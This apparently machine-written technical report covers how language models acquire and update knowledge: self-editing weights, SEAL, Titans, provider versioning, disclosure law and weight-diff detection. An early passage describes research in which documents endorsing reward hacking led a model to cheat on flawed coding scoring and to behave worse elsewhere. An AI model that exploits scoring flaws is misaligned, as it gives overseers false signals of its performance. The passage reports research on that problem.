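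In one study, researchers tried to build a model that treats any fact in a special part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They trained it on documents about many different facts, placing the relevant fact before each document. On questions requiring indirect reasoning, the model used new facts almost as often as models that had them in their weights, and it often didn't mention where the facts came from. However, it abandoned the facts more easily than those models did when a user pushed back. A model can therefore answer reworded and indirect questions well even when the fact exists only in its prompt.

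*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) suggests that a model can endorse a view in tests without that view shaping how it learns later. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, as acceptable and useful. The model endorsed this view far more than the original did on every belief test, including debates. They then trained it on coding problems with flawed scoring, where it learned to cheat. Such training can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. A prompt with the same message as the documents prevented this, but training on the documents did not, and the model ended up behaving worse than models that had never seen them. In another experiment, documents that created a new association did steer later learning as intended, so the researchers suspect that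 overriding an existing association is harder. The result may not carry over to replacing one prime minister with another, which also overrides an existing association but concerns a plain fact rather than a judgment about acceptable behavior.

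## Models that change their own weights

Language models wrote the synthetic documents in the experiments above, but people chose the facts, ran the training and decided which version to keep. In several research designs, the model being updated does some of that work itself. In some, the weights change while the model reads. In others, the model writes its own training examples, or works out new values for its weights by reasoning about them.

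### Training while reading

Test-time training means training a model on the material it has just received, before it answers. Suppose a user supplies a long report and asks a question about it. The software runs a few training steps on the report, often changing only a LoRA adapter, and then lets the model answer. These steps usually minimize the ordinary next-token loss on the report. While the adapter stays attached, the model's weights hold some information from the report. Normally the software then discards the adapter, and the next user gets the original model.

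An operator could keep the adapter and merge it into the weights, which would be fine-tuning of the kind described earlier, with the same risks. A better answer within the session is therefore weak evidence that the improvement will last beyond it.

*Titans* (2025) describes an architecture with a long-term memory that keeps training as the model reads. This memory is a neural network whose weights change in response to the text, while attention handles a limited window of recent text. Another set of learned weights holds knowledge about the task and doesn't depend on the current text.

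The memory works with keys and values, much like the feed-forward layers in Meng's account. For each token, the model computes a key $k$ and a value $v$, checks how far the memory's output for $k$ is from $v$, and corrects the memory accordingly. Unexpected material causes large corrections, so the designers call the signal surprise. In simplified form, the update is

$$M \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,M - \eta\,\nabla_M \|M(k) - v\|^2$$

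$M$ stands for the memory's weights, $\eta$ sets the step size, and $\alpha$ makes old content fade. For example, suppose the memory is a single matrix that starts as all zeros, with $k = (1, 0)$, $v = (0, 1)$, $\eta = 0.25$ and no fading. It returns $(0, 0.5)$ for this key after one step, $(0, 0.75)$ after two and $(0, 0.875)$ after three. Each repetition produces half as much surprise as the last and changes the memory half as much.

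Fading limits how long an entry lasts in memory. If $\alpha$ stayed at 0.001, about 37% of an entry would remain after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000. The trained model adjusts $\alpha$ from token to token, so some entries can last longer. But in ordinary use the memory resets to its starting weights when a new text begins, so whatever it learned from the previous text is lost.

The Titans experiments covered language modeling, commonsense reasoning, finding a detail hidden in a long text, forecasting and DNA sequences, and the models handled inputs of more than two million tokens. None of these tasks measures what a model retains after a restart. The results were also hard to check because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unspecified, so *Titans Revisited* (2025) rebuilt the design from scratch.

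*Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea from one changing memory to several that change at different speeds. Its "continuum memory system" replaces a single feed-forward block with a series of them, and each block collects corrections over its own interval before applying them. One block might change every few hundred tokens and another every few million. The fast blocks pick up the latest text but soon lose it, while the slow ones keep older material. If an operator never reset the slow blocks, the model's learning would outlast a session.

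The paper compares this system with ordinary feed-forward layers and examines how to turn an already trained model into a continual learner. The researchers also varied the number of memory levels in their model, Hope, and tested it on finding one item among similar decoys in a long text, answering questions about patient records and answering questions about scientific papers. All three tests supply the relevant text in the session, so they measure how well the model uses its context. Testing lasting knowledge would mean giving the model a month of news, clearing the input and questioning it a week later.

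### Models that write their own training examples

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which the model prepares its own fine-tuning. Given a new text, the model writes a "self-edit", which may contain restatements of the information, training settings such as the learning rate, or calls to tools that produce more data. SEAL then uses the self-edit to fine-tune the model in the ordinary way. Unlike the memory in Titans, the changed weights persist.

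At first the model has no particular talent for writing self-edits, so the researchers train that skill with reinforcement learning. If $w$ stands for the current weights, one round looks like this:

$$e \sim p_w(\,\cdot \mid \text{text}), \qquad w' = \text{fine-tune}(w, e), \qquad r = \text{score}(w')$$

The model writes a self-edit $e$, fine-tuning on it produces new weights $w'$, and the updated model takes a test. Its score $r$ is the reward, and self-edits that lead to high scores become more likely in later rounds. Given an article about Andy Burnham's appointment, one self-edit might repeat the headline, while another adds "Keir Starmer has left office" and a question that starts from Burnham's name. If the second produced better answers, the model would learn to write more self-edits like it. SEAL could therefore lead a model to vary its wording and state facts in both directions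 without being told to.

Zweiger's team tested SEAL on incorporating knowledge from texts and on generalizing from a few examples, and they call it a promising step toward self-directed adaptation. Of the designs that learn from what they read, SEAL is the closest to this report's subject, because it targets facts and its changes last. Its obvious drawbacks are that every reward requires a round of fine-tuning followed by a test, and that the test needs questions with trusted answers. A self-edit may also contain a mistake, which lowers the reward only if the questions cover it. The final step is still fine-tuning, so letting the model write the data doesn't by itself prevent catastrophic forgetting.

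### Astra's repair of a small model

SEAL uses an optimizer to compute the weight changes. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) instead asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, better at mathematics by choosing new weight values itself. Astra could use Python to inspect and change the weights, and could request 50 runs of the small model, each on up to hundreds of practice problems, but it could not train the model.

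Astra found that the small model often repeated itself until it hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. According to Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, it traced the repetition to one direction in the hidden state, which the feed-forward layers at two depths were writing, and subtracted that direction from 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. A standard formula for weakening what a matrix $W$ writes along a direction $u$ of length one is

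$$W' = W - \alpha\,uu^\top W$$

If $W$ used to output $(3, 4)$ for some input and $u$ is $(1, 0)$, then $\alpha = 1$ changes the output to $(0, 4)$, and $\alpha = 0.05$ changes it to $(2.85, 4)$. Only the part of the output along $u$ changes.

The search took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during a service outage, as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*. Franzen also gives the results:

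| | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the others, because a model that almost never finishes an answer has little chance to show what it can do. Goedecke (2026) makes the same point in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, saying that the small model's problem was getting stuck in loops, not being bad at mathematics. A control supports this reading. When Takehi's team had Astra try the same thing on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Gemma's score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

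Maier credits the team with releasing complete logs but notes that it ran Astra only once at each budget. With 25 runs of the small model instead of 50, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%, so luck may have played a large part. The team also didn't compare the edit with simpler ways to stop loops. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) reports that an audit recovered much of the performance by changing only configuration settings.

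### A model that edits itself

Astra is far stronger than the model it edited. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the job of editing its own weights. In their main experiment, a session went as follows:

1. The model answered 256 practice problems in mathematics and received its graded answers, with a count of those that had run out of tokens.
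2. In each turn, it could run code that read or changed its weights, read its hidden states on chosen texts, or request a paired test, in which the original and edited weights answered the same problems with the same random seeds. It had 200 code runs, 20 runs of the network and three hours.
3. If it wanted to keep an edit, the software tested that edit once on 256 reserved problems that the model could not read.
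4. The model saw the result and either submitted the edit or withdrew it.

The software blocked gradients and optimizers throughout. The model's own reasoning ran on the unedited weights, so a bad edit couldn't impair the editor.

Five of the first eight sessions ended in withdrawal. In three of these, everything the model tried had failed its own tests, and in the other two, the gain on the reserved problems was only 0.2 percentage points. Fan's team evaluated the three submitted edits on 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each. The original model got 57.2% right. Session 1's edit added 0.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Session 2's added 4.0 points, and session 8's added 6.6 (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 8.1).

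Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. The paper's description of the model's accuracy as only rising over the sessions therefore misleadingly suggests accumulated learning. The three gains came from separate attempts, and three unrelated results would fall in rising order by chance one time in six. The experiment doesn't test whether a second edit can build on a first without damaging it, which is where fact editors run into trouble.

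The team also tested the model on a known fault. In a copy of the model, they overwrote eight rows of one output matrix in layer 30 with noise 200 times as large as the matrix's usual spread. The copy then solved nothing. The team told the 27B model, running on its healthy weights, only that some values in the copy were corrupted. The model compared the largest weight in each matrix it checked with the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in a layer 30 matrix and no more than about 162 in the others. The model then capped extreme weights in that matrix and in 19 others that it had wrongly flagged as suspect.

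The repaired copy solved 33.0% of 200 new problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Applying only the change to layer 30 would have solved 55.0%. Although the model had tested its repair only on text, accuracy on six sets of image questions also rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and about nine in ten of its code runs on its own weights produced errors. The 4-billion-parameter model made changes that reduced its score to zero in every paired test and removed them only at the end. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan's team concludes that self-rewriting emerges as models get larger.

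The repair task supports that fairly well, since each size faced the same kind of damage with the same tools, though only once. The evidence from self-improvement is weaker. When all four sizes worked with answers of up to 16,384 tokens, the 27B model withdrew its edit too, so none improved. That model succeeded only in sessions whose tests capped answers at 4,096 tokens, which let it run more experiments. The smaller models had no such sessions.

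### Better skill without new facts

Fan's results make it possible to check where the gain came from. An answer that runs out of tokens before the model stops reasoning counts as wrong, so dividing the correct answers by the finished ones gives the accuracy of the answers that the model completed:

| | Correct | Ran out of tokens | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.2% | 33.6% | 86.1% |
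| After session 2's edit | 61.3% | 28.8% | 86.1% |
| After session 8's edit | 63.8% | 26.1% | 86.3% |

The edited models finished more answers, but the share of finished answers that were correct (last column) barely changed. The newly finished problems were probably harder than average, so the edits may have helped a little in other ways, but almost all of the gain is consistent with fixing one fault, the failure to finish answers.

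The edits in sessions 2 and 8 support the same conclusion, and neither session gave the model any news to learn. In session 8, the model added 0.5 to the "time-step bias" of all 48 linear-attention layers, a setting that affects how fast those layers let earlier text fade. Adding the same number everywhere can change how long a model reasons, but it can't encode a fact such as who won an election. Session 2's edit used the direction that separated finished from unfinished answers and set $\alpha$ to 5, which reverses the signal along that direction and makes it four times as strong.

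Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, provide a broader comparison. They had Astra edit two Qwen models in 16 separate searches, with seven kinds of test. These are results for the 0.8-billion-parameter model on held-out questions:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.35% | 37.80% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 21.40% | 58.12% |
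| Scientific calculation (SciBench) | 1.38% | 18.49% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 34.17% | 35.07% |
| Medicine (MedXpertQA) | 10.57% | 10.81% |

Scores on the two knowledge tests hardly changed, and Astra discarded its edits for both tests and kept the original weights. On the 9-billion-parameter model, its candidate edits slightly lowered both scores. Astra presumably has far more medical knowledge than a model of this size and so had facts to contribute, but in 50 runs it found no way to add them to the smaller model's weights. Both tests also require some reasoning, so they don't cleanly separate knowledge from reasoning.

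The mathematics edit in the table changed only 1,023 weights. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, these could hold about 460 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph. Even if all 16 bits of each weight carried information, they could hold only 2 kilobytes, so the model must already have had most of the mathematics it showed after the edit. Two repeat searches changed more than a million weights each and gained 5.0 and 27.3 points, so the number of changed weights did not determine the benefit.

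A rise in factual scores wouldn't prove that a model had gained knowledge either. Fan's damaged copy went from almost nothing to 70.2% on image questions, although the values written into its damaged rows had no measurable resemblance to the originals. The repair capped the noise, which let the rest of the network work again. Similarly, a model that loops before it can name the capital of Peru would do better on geography once someone fixed the loop, without learning any. A test for new knowledge has to use facts that the earlier weights could not have contained.

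### Facts written line by line

Language models can write facts into weights without gradients if they also choose the architecture. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to build small models that answer school science questions, giving them only ten labeled examples. All three built tables that a fixed program searched. Claude's first version contained 4,288 facts, one per row, such as "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly". The program scored a possible answer by finding a row that matched both the question and that answer.

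This model got 50.8% of 3,530 four-choice questions right, and a later version reached 54.4%. An ordinary 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on such questions scored 82.1%. Deleting a random row changed about one answer on average, which is far better isolation than most fact editors achieve. But when Claude wrote the same facts into a Transformer, the Transformer did worse than a plain keyword search of the sentences. Ok and Lee attribute this to interference between overlapping keys, which also affects ROME and its successors.

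The table's rows are among the model's parameters, so its facts are literally stored in weights. But the table is more like a searchable list than a language model's knowledge, because an answer usually depends on one matching row.

Edits to ordinary language models can also be narrow. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) had leading models edit weaker ones to perform tasks, using sixteen examples. The edits matched fine-tuning, but they kept working under a new wording only if the editor knew that wording would be scored. A model that updates its own facts would need its edits to work on questions it can't foresee.

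### Absorbing a month of news

WikiBigEdit contains half a million questions drawn from about five months of changes to Wikidata, or roughly 100,000 questions a month. Each design lacks something different that it would need to handle updates at that rate.

To retain a month of news, test-time training would need a way to keep its updates, identify which sessions contain reliable news and protect older knowledge as the updates accumulate, perhaps with replay. Titans would need a memory that survives a restart and fades over months instead of within a text. Nested Learning could store the news in its slowest-updating blocks, but those blocks would need enough capacity, and the model's operator would have to decide whether all users share them.

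SEAL needs the fewest new parts: a stream of trusted articles, questions to check what the model has learned, and a defense against forgetting over thousands of updates. In O'Neill's experiments, models lost much of what they had learned after only twenty facts, which suggests that preventing forgetting is the hardest of the three.

Self-rewriting would need more work before a model could use it to learn from the news. The session would have to supply news articles and test the model on rewordings, implications and old knowledge as well as mathematics. The model would also need to find the right weight change for a fact without the gradients that ROME uses to search for its new value. It might do this by running itself with the article in the prompt, reading the resulting hidden state and writing a matrix change that reproduces that state when the article is absent. None of the self-rewriting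 sessions tried this.

Speed is another obstacle. At one fact per three-hour session, adding 100,000 facts would take about 34 years, and running sessions in parallel might produce conflicting edits. Kim's external edit layer adds a fact in 12 milliseconds, or 100,000 in 20 minutes, but it does so by storing records outside the original weights.

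## How companies update released models and what they disclose

Companies that sell access to language models mostly avoid the problem of adding one update on top of another. They train a new version, release it under a new name and later retire the old one. Between releases, the models get recent news through search. But sometimes a company changes a model and keeps its name. Outsiders who want to know what happened to the weights must rely on version names, release notes and model cards (short documents that describe a model). In the European Union, the law also requires a summary of the training data.

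### What a version name fixes

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that each model ID always refers to the same snapshot, a fixed version of the model's weights, and that an updated version gets a new ID. Older Claude models have dated IDs, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. The shorter name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. IDs since the 4.6 generation have no date, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but refers to one fixed snapshot.

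Google sometimes redirects a specific version name to a different model. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, it deprecated the model and began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Someone who queried gemini-3.7-flash in September and again in November would have tested two different models. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists the same deprecation and redirect for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1 December. Google also offers aliases that are meant to switch between models, such as gemini-flash-latest, which switched to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

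OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to lock in one version of a model. It lists only one snapshot for GPT-6 Astra, and the snapshot's name, gpt-6-astra, has no date to distinguish it from a later revision.

A fixed snapshot of a model can still start giving different answers. Anthropic may change the software around the model, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, without changing the model's ID. The company says such a change is the most likely cause if a snapshot starts behaving differently. This is plausible, because changing the sampling temperature alone can make a rare answer several times as common. But customers have to trust Anthropic that the weights stayed the same.

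The knowledge in fixed weights also goes out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a training data cutoff of January 2026 for that model and a retirement date no earlier than 9 June 2027. A customer who uses the model until then will be relying on internal knowledge more than 16 months old.

### How old the knowledge is

These are the stated cutoffs for several current models. The last column counts from the end of the cutoff month to the release.

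| Model | Released | Stated knowledge cutoff | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | June 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | June 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
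| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains | 5 months, or 19 |

The Claude cutoffs come from Anthropic's *Models overview*, and the release date of Fable 5.2 comes from LLMReference's *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic* (2026). The table leaves out two newer flagship models: Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on 13 October, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released on 17 November according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*.

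Going by these dates, none of the six models could name Andy Burnham as prime minister without search or other added text. But OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published to comply with EU law, gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date for data collection, so the April cutoff evidently doesn't cover all of Astra's training data. OpenAI's web crawling for the model ended in about May, but the summary also lists conversations from products such as ChatGPT, data from partners and material written by professionals. Any of these could have mentioned Burnham in late July, so Astra may have learned his name, though perhaps from very few examples.

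Google filled in the same part of the EU form differently. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the open Gemma 4 models, Google gives their knowledge cutoff, January 2025, as the latest date of data collection. It also reports training them on text generated by Gemini 3 models, the first of which it released in November 2025, so some of the data is probably much newer than the stated date. That wouldn't necessarily make Gemma's knowledge newer, because the Gemini 3 family's own knowledge also largely ends in January 2025. A reader comparing the two companies' forms might easily miss the difference between when data was collected and when a model's knowledge ends.

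Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) says users should expect newer information in some domains, but that in others the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. The model builds on Gemini 3.7 Flash. One explanation is that Google trained an older model further on newer text about selected subjects, which would leave the rest of its knowledge unchanged. The card doesn't confirm this, and it refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card for the training data.

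New Claude versions don't always have newer knowledge. The October version of Anthropic's *Models overview* already listed a June 2026 cutoff for Fable 5.1, and its recent successor, Fable 5.2, has new weights but the same cutoff. Successive models may share much of their pretraining data and differ mainly in later training, although matching cutoffs alone don't prove this.

### New knowledge under an old name

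The clearest documented case of a company updating a model's knowledge without changing its name dates from 29 January 2025. OpenAI announced that it had extended the training data of GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, from November 2023 to June 2024. ChatGPT users still saw the name "GPT-4o" that week. devicebase's *Deeper understanding and analysis of image uploads* (2025) reproduces the release note, and Zenken's *ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff Has Moved to June 2024* (2025) gives the same dates.

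A later training cutoff requires training, so OpenAI's note implies that the weights changed. In the note, OpenAI doesn't specify whether it trained the existing weights further or replaced them with weights from a new training run. The company also said that newer training data helps the model frame its web searches. A model whose training data doesn't mention a politician, for example, may not search for their name.

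The research group Epoch AI lists the updated GPT-4o as a separate model in its database, under the entry *GPT-4o (Jan 2025)*. This is sensible because test results from December 2024 and February 2025 might otherwise appear under one name, as if they described the same weights.

Other entries in OpenAI's release notes are harder to interpret. In February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in both ChatGPT and its programming interface to improve "response style and quality", again without renaming it. This could have involved new weights, new instructions or both. In its *Model release notes* three weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a more conversational personality for the same model and said that it had changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives. The notes thus list changes to the weights and changes to the context together, and unless an entry mentions training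 data or a system prompt, readers may not be able to tell what changed.

### Private fine-tuning and stored memories

Customers can sometimes change a commercial model's weights themselves. Google lets Vertex AI customers adapt Gemini models with LoRA, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a preview of reinforcement learning fine-tuning, which Google added through its cloud console in September 2026. The customer supplies the reward function, a program or another model that scores answers. Astra, by contrast, doesn't support fine-tuning.

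This kind of reinforcement learning is better for teaching a model skills than news. A model that begins 2% of its answers with "Andy" would be rewarded for naming Burnham only about once in fifty attempts, and a model whose training data never included his name would almost never be rewarded. Fine-tuning on written examples avoids this problem. Both methods update the model for only one customer, so everyone else still gets the old answer.

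Memory features can look like learning, but they don't change the model's weights. Transformer explains that when Claude appears to remember a user, it is drawing on chat information that the software keeps in a separate database. Suppose a user tells such an assistant in August that Burnham is prime minister, and the software saves a note of this. If the user asks in September who is prime minister, the software may retrieve the note and place it in the context, allowing the assistant to answer correctly. A second user without the note would get the old answer from the same weights, and so would the first user if the note were deleted.

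Conversations can still affect the weights of later models if companies use them as training data. OpenAI reports that it may train on conversations in products such as ChatGPT, depending on users' settings. But it answers "no" to the form's separate question about whether it trained Astra on interactions with Astra itself. OpenAI completed the form the day before release, so its answer does little to rule out later training on such interactions.

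Some statements by providers could be mistaken for confirmation that a model's weights continuously change as people chat with it. Anthropic writes that it is "constantly updating Claude's data", but the sentence introduces a list of separate models, each with its own cutoff. Google says that it may "periodically update models" after the date stated for Gemma 4, but does not say whether it has done so or whether such an update would come from use.

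### The forecasts for 2026

Continual learning means retaining what is learned from a stream of new material without losing earlier knowledge. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" that the field wouldn't solve within a few years. Two people at Anthropic were more optimistic. In August, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The publication Transformer quoted all three in early 2026.

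Researchers closer to the methods were more cautious. Ali Behrouz, lead author of *Nested Learning*, the Google design with fast and slow memory blocks, doubted that the work was enough to reach continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, thought it probably just made a model "forget a little bit less". He also objected that people still had to prepare the training data and decide which parts of the model changed and when. The roboticist Chris Paxton noted that the largest version had only 1.3 billion parameters and seemed far from practical use.

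By December 2026, Anthropic's public products had not fulfilled Douglas's prediction, at least if it meant weights that keep learning after release. The company still promises not to update the weights behind an existing model ID, so a customer who talks to Fable 5.2 all year can't change its shared weights. That doesn't rule out a research result or an internal system, and other companies may have gone further.

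Much depends on what "satisfying" means. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued that scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. On that view, an assistant with a large context window, good search and well-kept notes might count, even though its weights stay the same. Such an assistant could keep up with the news, but it would have to find and reread the relevant text each time, and it couldn't use a fact that its search missed.

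Companies also have reasons not to release a model that learns from its users, even if they could build one. As described earlier, such a model could spread one user's false claims to others and invalidate safety tests. Business customers who want consistent behavior may also prefer fixed weights. The lack of such a product is therefore only moderate evidence about how far the research has come.

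### When a company has to disclose an update

EU law requires companies to disclose some updates. Any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a summary of the model's training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that trains the model further must update this summary if the additional data changes what the summary should contain. Materially significant changes require an immediate update, while smaller ones can wait for a six-monthly revision. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these requirements since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

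This rule concerns the sources of the training data, so a summary doesn't have to state which facts a model learned. It may not even reveal that the model was updated. Several versions can share a summary if its contents would be the same for each and the provider makes clear which versions it covers. OpenAI applies its Astra summary to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so the same document could stay online even if OpenAI changed the weights offered under that name. It is doubtful that this open-ended phrase is as clear as the Commission intends.

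Compliance has been patchy. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin collected and graded the summaries. Their *GPAI Training Transparency* counts 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but for which they found none, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. The summary for Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Small developers such as the French company Pleias got the top grades. AIAL notes that the summary for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 doesn't indicate whether the model continues to train on new data after the last collection date. This is the most important omission for someone trying to find out whether a released model is still learning.

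As enacted in 2024, a comparable California law requires developers to publish documentation about training data before they release a substantial modification of a generative AI system, which includes retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes how the system performs. But the documentation can be very general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes the data for the company's systems collectively, as a mixture of public, partner, user and synthetic data amounting to trillions of tokens. A reader couldn't tell from this description when a particular model received newer data.

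### Proving which weights produced an answer

To offer more than a promise, a provider could start by publishing a hash of each model's weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256. If the weights are public, anyone can compute the hash and compare it. If they are secret, the hash still commits the provider to one file, which an auditor could later check. But users of an endpoint receive only text, so they can't use the hash to check that the provider is serving the model it was computed from.

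Secure hardware can close much of that gap. Some processors run programs in a protected area and contain a secret signing key from the manufacturer. When the serving software starts, the processor hashes it and signs a report containing the hash. The software can then hash the weights it loads and add that hash to the signed report. A user checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, a procedure called remote attestation. The user's encrypted connection also has to end inside the protected area, or the provider could show a report from one machine and send answers from another. The user still has to trust the manufacturer and the protection itself, and someone has to inspect the serving software to confirm it does what it should.

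A cryptographic proof needs no trusted chip. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash but also allows proofs about the hidden numbers. For each answer, it then proves that the committed weights produced the output. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying a weight matrix $W$ by a list of numbers $x$. To check a claimed result $y$, the verifier picks a list of random numbers $r$ after the provider has committed, and asks for a proof that

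$$r^\top y = r^\top W x$$

This replaces thousands of equations, one for each row of $W$, with a single one. Suppose $W$ has rows $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$ and $x = (1, 1)$, so the true result is $(3, 7)$. If the provider claims $(3, 8)$ and the verifier picks $r = (5, 2)$, the left side is 31 and the right side is 29, which exposes the false claim. In real systems, the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime $p$, and a wrong result passes one check with probability $1/p$. The right side is a weighted sum of the entries of $W$, and the provider can use suitable commitments to prove its value without revealing the entries.

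The provider has to do this for every layer, and steps other than multiplication need more complicated proofs. This takes far more computation than running the model, so it is hard to do for every answer from a very large model. The proof must also cover the complete input. If it leaves out hidden instructions, the user learns which weights ran but not all the text the model received.

Even a perfect proof of which weights a provider served does not show what knowledge they contain. Training a model to be more polite changes its hash as completely as training it on facts about Burnham. Saving the same weights with fewer digits also changes the hash, though it may leave the model's knowledge almost untouched. A matching hash is more informative because it shows that the weights stayed the same. If a provider proves that it served the same weights in July and September, and the answer changed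 from Starmer to Burnham, the model's internal knowledge did not change, so the new name must have come from added text, different serving software or chance.

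## Finding changes when the weights are public

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can find out whether they changed by comparing the old and new files, without a cryptographic proof. This comparison is easy, as Li, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*. But the weights can change without changing the model's knowledge. For example, swapping two neurons in a feed-forward layer, by swapping two rows of the layer's first matrix and the matching columns of its second, changes thousands of weights but leaves the model's answers the same. To find out whether a change affected the model's knowledge, an observer has to study the pattern of the changes or compare what the two versions compute.

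### Subtracting one version from the other

If $W$ is a weight matrix in the old version and $W'$ the same matrix in the new one, the difference $D = W' - W$ shows where the weights changed and by how much. The rank of $D$, the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to $D$, is also informative.

A ROME edit leaves a difference of rank one because it adds just one such product. For a small example, let $C$ be the identity matrix and take

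$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k = (1, 0, 1), \qquad v = (5, -3, 8)$$

The layer currently returns $(3, 1, 2)$ for this key, so the correction is $(2, -4, 6)$. Dividing by $k^\top k = 2$ gives the column $(1, -2, 3)$, and the edited matrix is

$$W' = W + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 3 & -2 \\ 3 & 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

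An observer with both versions subtracts one from the other:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ -2 & 0 & -2 \\ 3 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every row of $D$ is a multiple of $(1, 0, 1)$. The rows of $W'$ show no such pattern, so it helps to have the original weights.

A merged LoRA adapter of rank 16 leaves a difference of rank 16 at most. In practice, rounding adds tiny errors when the developer saves the merged weights, so the exact rank may be much higher. The observer can get around this with a singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into rank-one pieces and orders them by size:

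$$D = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each $\sigma_i$, called a singular value, gives the size of one piece. For the merged adapter, up to 16 singular values are clearly larger than the rest, which are close to zero.

Full fine-tuning has no such limit, but how many weights change depends on the kind of training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning left more than 70% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning changed most of them. A change to only a few weights can still have high rank. Changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix affects 0.02% of its entries but can produce a difference of rank 4,096. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found sparse, full-rank changes in every layer.

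| What the developer did | Which weights differ | Rank of the difference in each matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised full fine-tuning | Most weights in every layer | Usually high |
| Reinforcement learning | Fewer than 30%, spread over all layers | Nearly full |
| Merged a rank-16 LoRA adapter | The matrices the adapter covers, usually in many layers | At most 16, apart from rounding |
| Edited one fact with ROME | One feed-forward matrix | 1 |
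| Edited 100 facts at once with MEMIT | One feed-forward matrix in each of several layers | Normally 100 |

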